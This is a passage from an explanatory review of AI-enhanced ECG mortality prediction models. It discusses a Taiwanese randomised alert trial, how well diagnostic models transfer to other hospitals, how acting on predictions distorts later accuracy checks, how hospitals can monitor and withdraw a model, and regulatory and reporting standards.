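The imported model flags six more deaths than age and sex do, but its 94 extra false alarms outweigh this gain because they count as much as about ten correctly flagged deaths. Its net benefit is therefore lower. After recalibration, the model has the higher net benefit, and its advantage over age and sex is equivalent to between five and six additional correct alarms per 1,000 patients, with no extra false alarms. Doctors may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable, so a decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds. If some patients left follow-up early, researchers can use a Kaplan–Meier curve to estimate the number of deaths among flagged patients.

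Most of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* did not report such an analysis. Even a good result would not show that a mortality model saves lives, because net benefit counts every correctly flagged death as a gain, including deaths that no treatment could have prevented. Net benefit can show that a model is worse than one based on age and sex, but only a trial can show whether patients do better when doctors see the predictions.

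### Silent running

Before such a trial, a hospital can run the model on live ECGs without showing doctors the results. This shows whether the files arrive in the right format, how quickly the model returns a result and how many alarms it would send. Chelsea and Westminster's study of heart-disease software uses this design.

A model can raise more alarms than expected, even at the hospital that built it. A Taiwanese team set its alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of risk in an earlier group of patients, a level that only 5% of that group exceeded. The alarm flagged roughly 10% of patients in emergency and inpatient departments, because they were sicker. Too many alarms can make doctors stop responding, and Lin and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians override 49% to 96% of clinical alerts.

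### The Taiwanese trial

The main randomised trial in this field tested that alarm. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved 39 doctors and 15,965 emergency and hospital patients with an average age of 61. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to the alert group or to usual care. If the model rated a patient in the alert group as high-risk, the doctor received a text message within minutes. The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events* quotes the message's instruction: "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." Doctors could also look up the results of low-risk patients in the alert group.

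The trial didn't prescribe any treatment. Chin Lin, one of its leaders, said in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) that the team didn't know what doctors should do after an alert, so it asked them to take the warning seriously and decide for themselves.

The table shows deaths within 90 days. The shares of patients flagged and the death rates among them come from *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a summary of the trial.

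| | Alert group | Usual care | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,001 | 7,964 | – |
| Flagged as high-risk | 8.9% | 8.6% | – |
| Deaths, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Deaths, flagged patients | 16% | 23% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| Cardiac deaths, flagged patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

Nearly all the benefit was among flagged patients, as expected if the alerts caused it. Among unflagged patients, these figures imply a death rate of about 2.4% with the system and 2.5% without it. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that the difference in effect between flagged and unflagged patients was statistically significant (p = 0.026). The alert group had about one fewer death per 14 flagged patients than the control group.

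The overall estimate of 17% fewer deaths is very uncertain. The interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.99, which corresponds to a reduction of between less than one and 13 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the true death rates were exactly those observed, a second trial of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of finding a significant difference.

The result for cardiac deaths is striking but rests on very few deaths, one or two in the alert group and about 16 in the control group. Deaths from all causes among flagged patients fell by 7 percentage points, and cardiac deaths accounted for only 2.2 of those points. Most of the patients apparently saved would therefore have died of something else, such as an infection. This is plausible, because in the control group the model also identified patients at high risk of dying from sepsis or cancer.

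It is unclear how the alerts reduced deaths. Flagged patients received more intensive care, and Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the benefit may come more from the extra attention and testing than from the predictions. The trial can't separate these effects because the control group received no alerts. An alert based on age and a standard early warning score might have worked just as well, and a third group with such an alert would have shown how much the ECG model contributed.

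Some evidence from outside cardiology supports Khera's point. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe an American system that predicts deterioration from vital signs, laboratory values and medical history. Nurses review its alerts remotely. Across 19 hospitals, 30-day mortality after an alert was 16% lower where the system was in use. The 19-hospital study wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a well-organised response to a warning can reduce deaths even if the warning doesn't come from an ECG.

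Both groups in Taiwan were also treated in the same hospitals at the same time. Doctors who learned from the alerts may have become more careful with control patients, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. But if flagged patients in the alert group filled scarce intensive-care beds, control patients may have received worse care, which would make the benefit look larger.

Thirteen of the researchers may benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. This doesn't invalidate the result, and Taj and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as low. But the model's weights are secret, so other researchers can't test it without the team's cooperation. The training code is public, and the team suggests using it with CODE-15%, but that would produce a different model, which no trial has tested.

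### What does one trial imply for other hospitals?

The trial shows that a mortality alert can save lives where its developers work. For the same to happen elsewhere, the model has to flag the right patients, doctors have to respond, and the hospital has to be able to give those patients more care. The model may not flag the right patients at a new site. An earlier mortality model from the same Taiwanese group did much worse in Brazilian primary care than in Taiwan.

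Even if the alerts had the same relative effect everywhere, they would save fewer lives where fewer flagged patients die under usual care. If 10% die under usual care, a hazard ratio of 0.69 means about 3 fewer deaths per 100 alerts, compared with 7 in Taiwan. The benefit would be smaller still in a hospital with no free intensive-care beds.

The Taiwanese trial does not appear to have been replicated yet. Taj and colleagues searched for studies published up to 31 May 2026 in which doctors in internal medicine or acute care used a model's predictions on live patients. They found nine, and the Taiwanese trial was the only randomised one with mortality as its primary outcome. They report moderate-certainty evidence that such systems improve the process of care and low-certainty evidence that they improve patient outcomes.

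### Models that detect disease

Prospective evidence is broader for ECG models that detect an existing disease. In the best known trial, EAGLE, researchers randomised 120 American primary-care teams. Some received a warning if a patient's ECG suggested a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar warning in Taiwanese hospital patients. A third trial, listed in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, used a digital stethoscope and ECG to look for weak hearts in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Lin and colleagues describe two more Taiwanese trials, of alerts for heart attacks and for atrial fibrillation.

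| Alert | Patients | Result measured | Usual care | With alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction (EAGLE) | 22,641 | New diagnoses | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Low ejection fraction (Taiwan) | 13,631 | New diagnoses | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Weak heart in or after pregnancy | 1,232 | Diagnoses | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Heart attack | 132 emergency cases | Time until doctors opened the artery | 96 minutes | 82 minutes |
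| Atrial fibrillation | 520 with a positive ECG | New prescriptions of blood thinners | 12.0% | 23.3% |

All five alerts changed what doctors found or did, but these results don't show that patients lived longer. In the Taiwanese trial of ejection-fraction alerts, 30-day mortality was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it, and the adjusted hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). Taj and colleagues rate that trial at high risk of bias because the researchers changed the definition of the primary outcome and the length of follow-up, and updated the trial's registration after data collection had ended. In the atrial fibrillation trial, rates of stroke and death did not differ significantly.

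The same gap exists for models that predict atrial fibrillation. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,003 older adults who wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. Monitoring found atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of those the model had rated high-risk and 1.6% of the others. The study didn't measure whether detecting the condition prevented strokes or deaths.

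### Why has diagnosis transferred better?

Diagnostic models have generally kept more of their accuracy at new sites. In a prospective study of outpatients, a Taiwanese model for low ejection fraction had an AUROC of 0.984 where it was developed and 0.945 elsewhere. Shaulian and colleagues report that a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, had an AUROC of 0.922 across hospitals in Bern, Oxford and Seoul. They also describe a study in Kenyan clinics in which a model for weak hearts had high sensitivity.

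The likely reason is that the disease is already present when the ECG is recorded. A weak heart affects the tracing in similar ways in Kenya and in the United States, and an ultrasound scan can confirm it the same day. A death three years later may have nothing to do with the heart, and it also depends on treatment, which differs between health systems. If this explanation is right, models that predict other future events should also transfer less well. The models that predict atrial fibrillation do, and one fell from 0.823 on its original data to 0.747 and 0.705 on data from elsewhere.

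Diagnostic models still have transfer problems. The low-ejection-fraction model's AUROC barely fell at the new site, but its sensitivity dropped from 92.6% to 63.6%, so it missed more than a third of cases. Shaulian and colleagues warn that many diagnostic studies include only patients who had a heart scan. Doctors order scans for people they already suspect of having heart disease, so results may be worse in the general population. According to Lin and colleagues, most prospective studies took place at the hospitals that developed the models.

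### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A mortality model learns how often patients died under the care they received. If doctors act on its predictions, patients' care changes, and so do the outcomes the hospital uses to check the model.

The Taiwanese trial shows how a useful model can look inaccurate. In the control group, 23% of flagged patients died, about nine times the rate among the others. In the alert group, 16% of flagged patients died, less than seven times the rate among the others. Suppose the model had correctly predicted a 23% risk for flagged patients. An auditor looking only at the alert group would conclude that it overestimated their risk by more than 40% and separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well. The hospital might then withdraw the model, even though its predictions looked wrong because the alerts had prevented deaths.

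A model's AUROC can also rise when its use harms patients. Suppose 100 patients have tracing A and 100 have tracing B, and all receive intensive care. Forty with tracing A and 20 with tracing B die, so a model trained on these outcomes predicts risks of 40% and 20%. The hospital then reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk below 30%, on the grounds that they are more likely to recover. In the next 200 patients, again split equally, 60 with tracing A die without intensive care, while deaths with tracing B stay at 20. The model's AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.71 because tracing A is now more strongly associated with death, but 20 more people have died. If the hospital retrains the model on the new outcomes, it will predict a 60% risk for tracing A, which will be accurate and will seem to justify the policy.

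Low predictions can also be dangerous. ECGs that show a large heart attack may have been followed by few deaths in the training data because doctors treated those patients at once. If a doctor delays treatment because the model predicts a low risk, the patient loses the care that kept deaths low. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model is safe. The hospital also has to record what doctors do after each prediction and compare their patients' outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors didn't see a prediction.

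### Monitoring and withdrawal

Models can also become less accurate over time, which is called drift, but not all do. Shaulian and colleagues cite a model for low ejection fraction whose performance remained stable.

Some warning signs appear within days. If the hospital updates its ECG software and the share of flagged patients jumps from 9% to 15%, something is probably wrong with the input. Changes in accuracy take longer to detect. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a month and a 90-day mortality of 4% has about 40 deaths in each month's group, which leaves the ratio of observed to expected deaths uncertain by about 30%. Three months of data reduce this to a little under 20%, but the hospital must also wait 90 days to learn the last patients' outcomes, or five years if the model predicts five-year mortality.

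A hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the alerts off and who has the authority to do it. It could suspend them whenever the alarm rate leaves an agreed range, and withdraw the model if the ratio of observed to expected deaths is clearly outside, say, 0.8 to 1.25. Because successful treatment also lowers this ratio, the most reliable check would use a small random group of patients for whom the alert stays hidden. Hiding alerts is easy to justify while their benefit is uncertain, but much harder once a hospital is convinced that they save lives.

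### Regulation and reporting standards

American law treats software that analyses an ECG signal as a medical device, even if it only advises a doctor. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers for test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. Its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, from December 2024, lets manufacturers get planned updates authorised in advance if they specify how they will test them. These updates can include adapting a model to individual hospitals.

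In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence before sale and active surveillance afterwards. Hospitals may build and use their own devices under certain conditions, for example if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. The EU's AI Act also requires the data used to develop and test a high-risk system to reflect the geographical and functional setting in which people will use it, which bears directly on transferring a model between hospitals. These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. In Great Britain, stricter rules on surveillance after sale have been in force since June 2025, and manufacturers must collect data on how their devices perform in use and report serious incidents.

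None of these rules sets a minimum C-index or requires a randomised trial for every model. Authorisation therefore doesn't show that a model will work at a particular hospital.

The FDA has cleared ECG software that detects a low ejection fraction and software that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation within a year. It is unclear whether any regulator has authorised an ECG model to predict death. The Taiwanese system was in use at 14 military hospitals by November 2023, but Merschel doesn't mention an authorisation. In late 2025, Lin and colleagues expected long-term risk prediction to stay mostly in research unless developers solve its problems with transfer.

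Reporting standards make it easier to judge the evidence. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers how the training and test data differ in setting, patients, predictors and outcomes, and how the model performs in important subgroups. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a study's risk of bias and whether it applies to their own patients, with separate questions for building a model and for testing it. CONSORT-AI is for trials, and its items include the software version and how people used the output. A study can meet all these standards even if its model works badly, but readers would be able to tell that from the report.

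### Use it now or wait for local trials?

The case for early use is strongest for short-term alerts in hospitals. Patients have already had the ECG, a doctor makes the final decision, and the Taiwanese trial found no sign of harm among unflagged patients. Hsieh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system*, estimate a cost of about $59,500 per death averted, although the interval runs from a small saving to $385,950. If the effect were the same elsewhere, a hospital with 10,000 such patients a year would have about 70 fewer deaths, and waiting several years for more trials would lead to preventable deaths.

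The case for waiting is that the evidence for this condition comes from a single trial. The model's developers ran the trial, and its main result only just reached statistical significance. A hospital that imports a different model has even less evidence. Doctors' supervision is also a limited safeguard, because they can't check the reason for a prediction and may ignore the alerts or trust them too much.

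After local validation and a silent run, a hospital could introduce the alerts as a trial and randomise only the flagged patients, since only they stand to benefit. If alerts reduce their mortality from 23% to 16%, a trial with about 1,000 flagged patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At Taiwan's alarm rate, that means screening about 11,000 people, fewer than the original trial enrolled. If the true effect is half as large, the hospital would need about 4,300 flagged patients and probably some partner hospitals.

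The case for early use is much weaker for five-year predictions in primary care. No trial has shown that acting on them helps patients, and a doctor who sees a high predicted risk may have little to offer beyond the care already justified by the patient's age, blood pressure and medical history.
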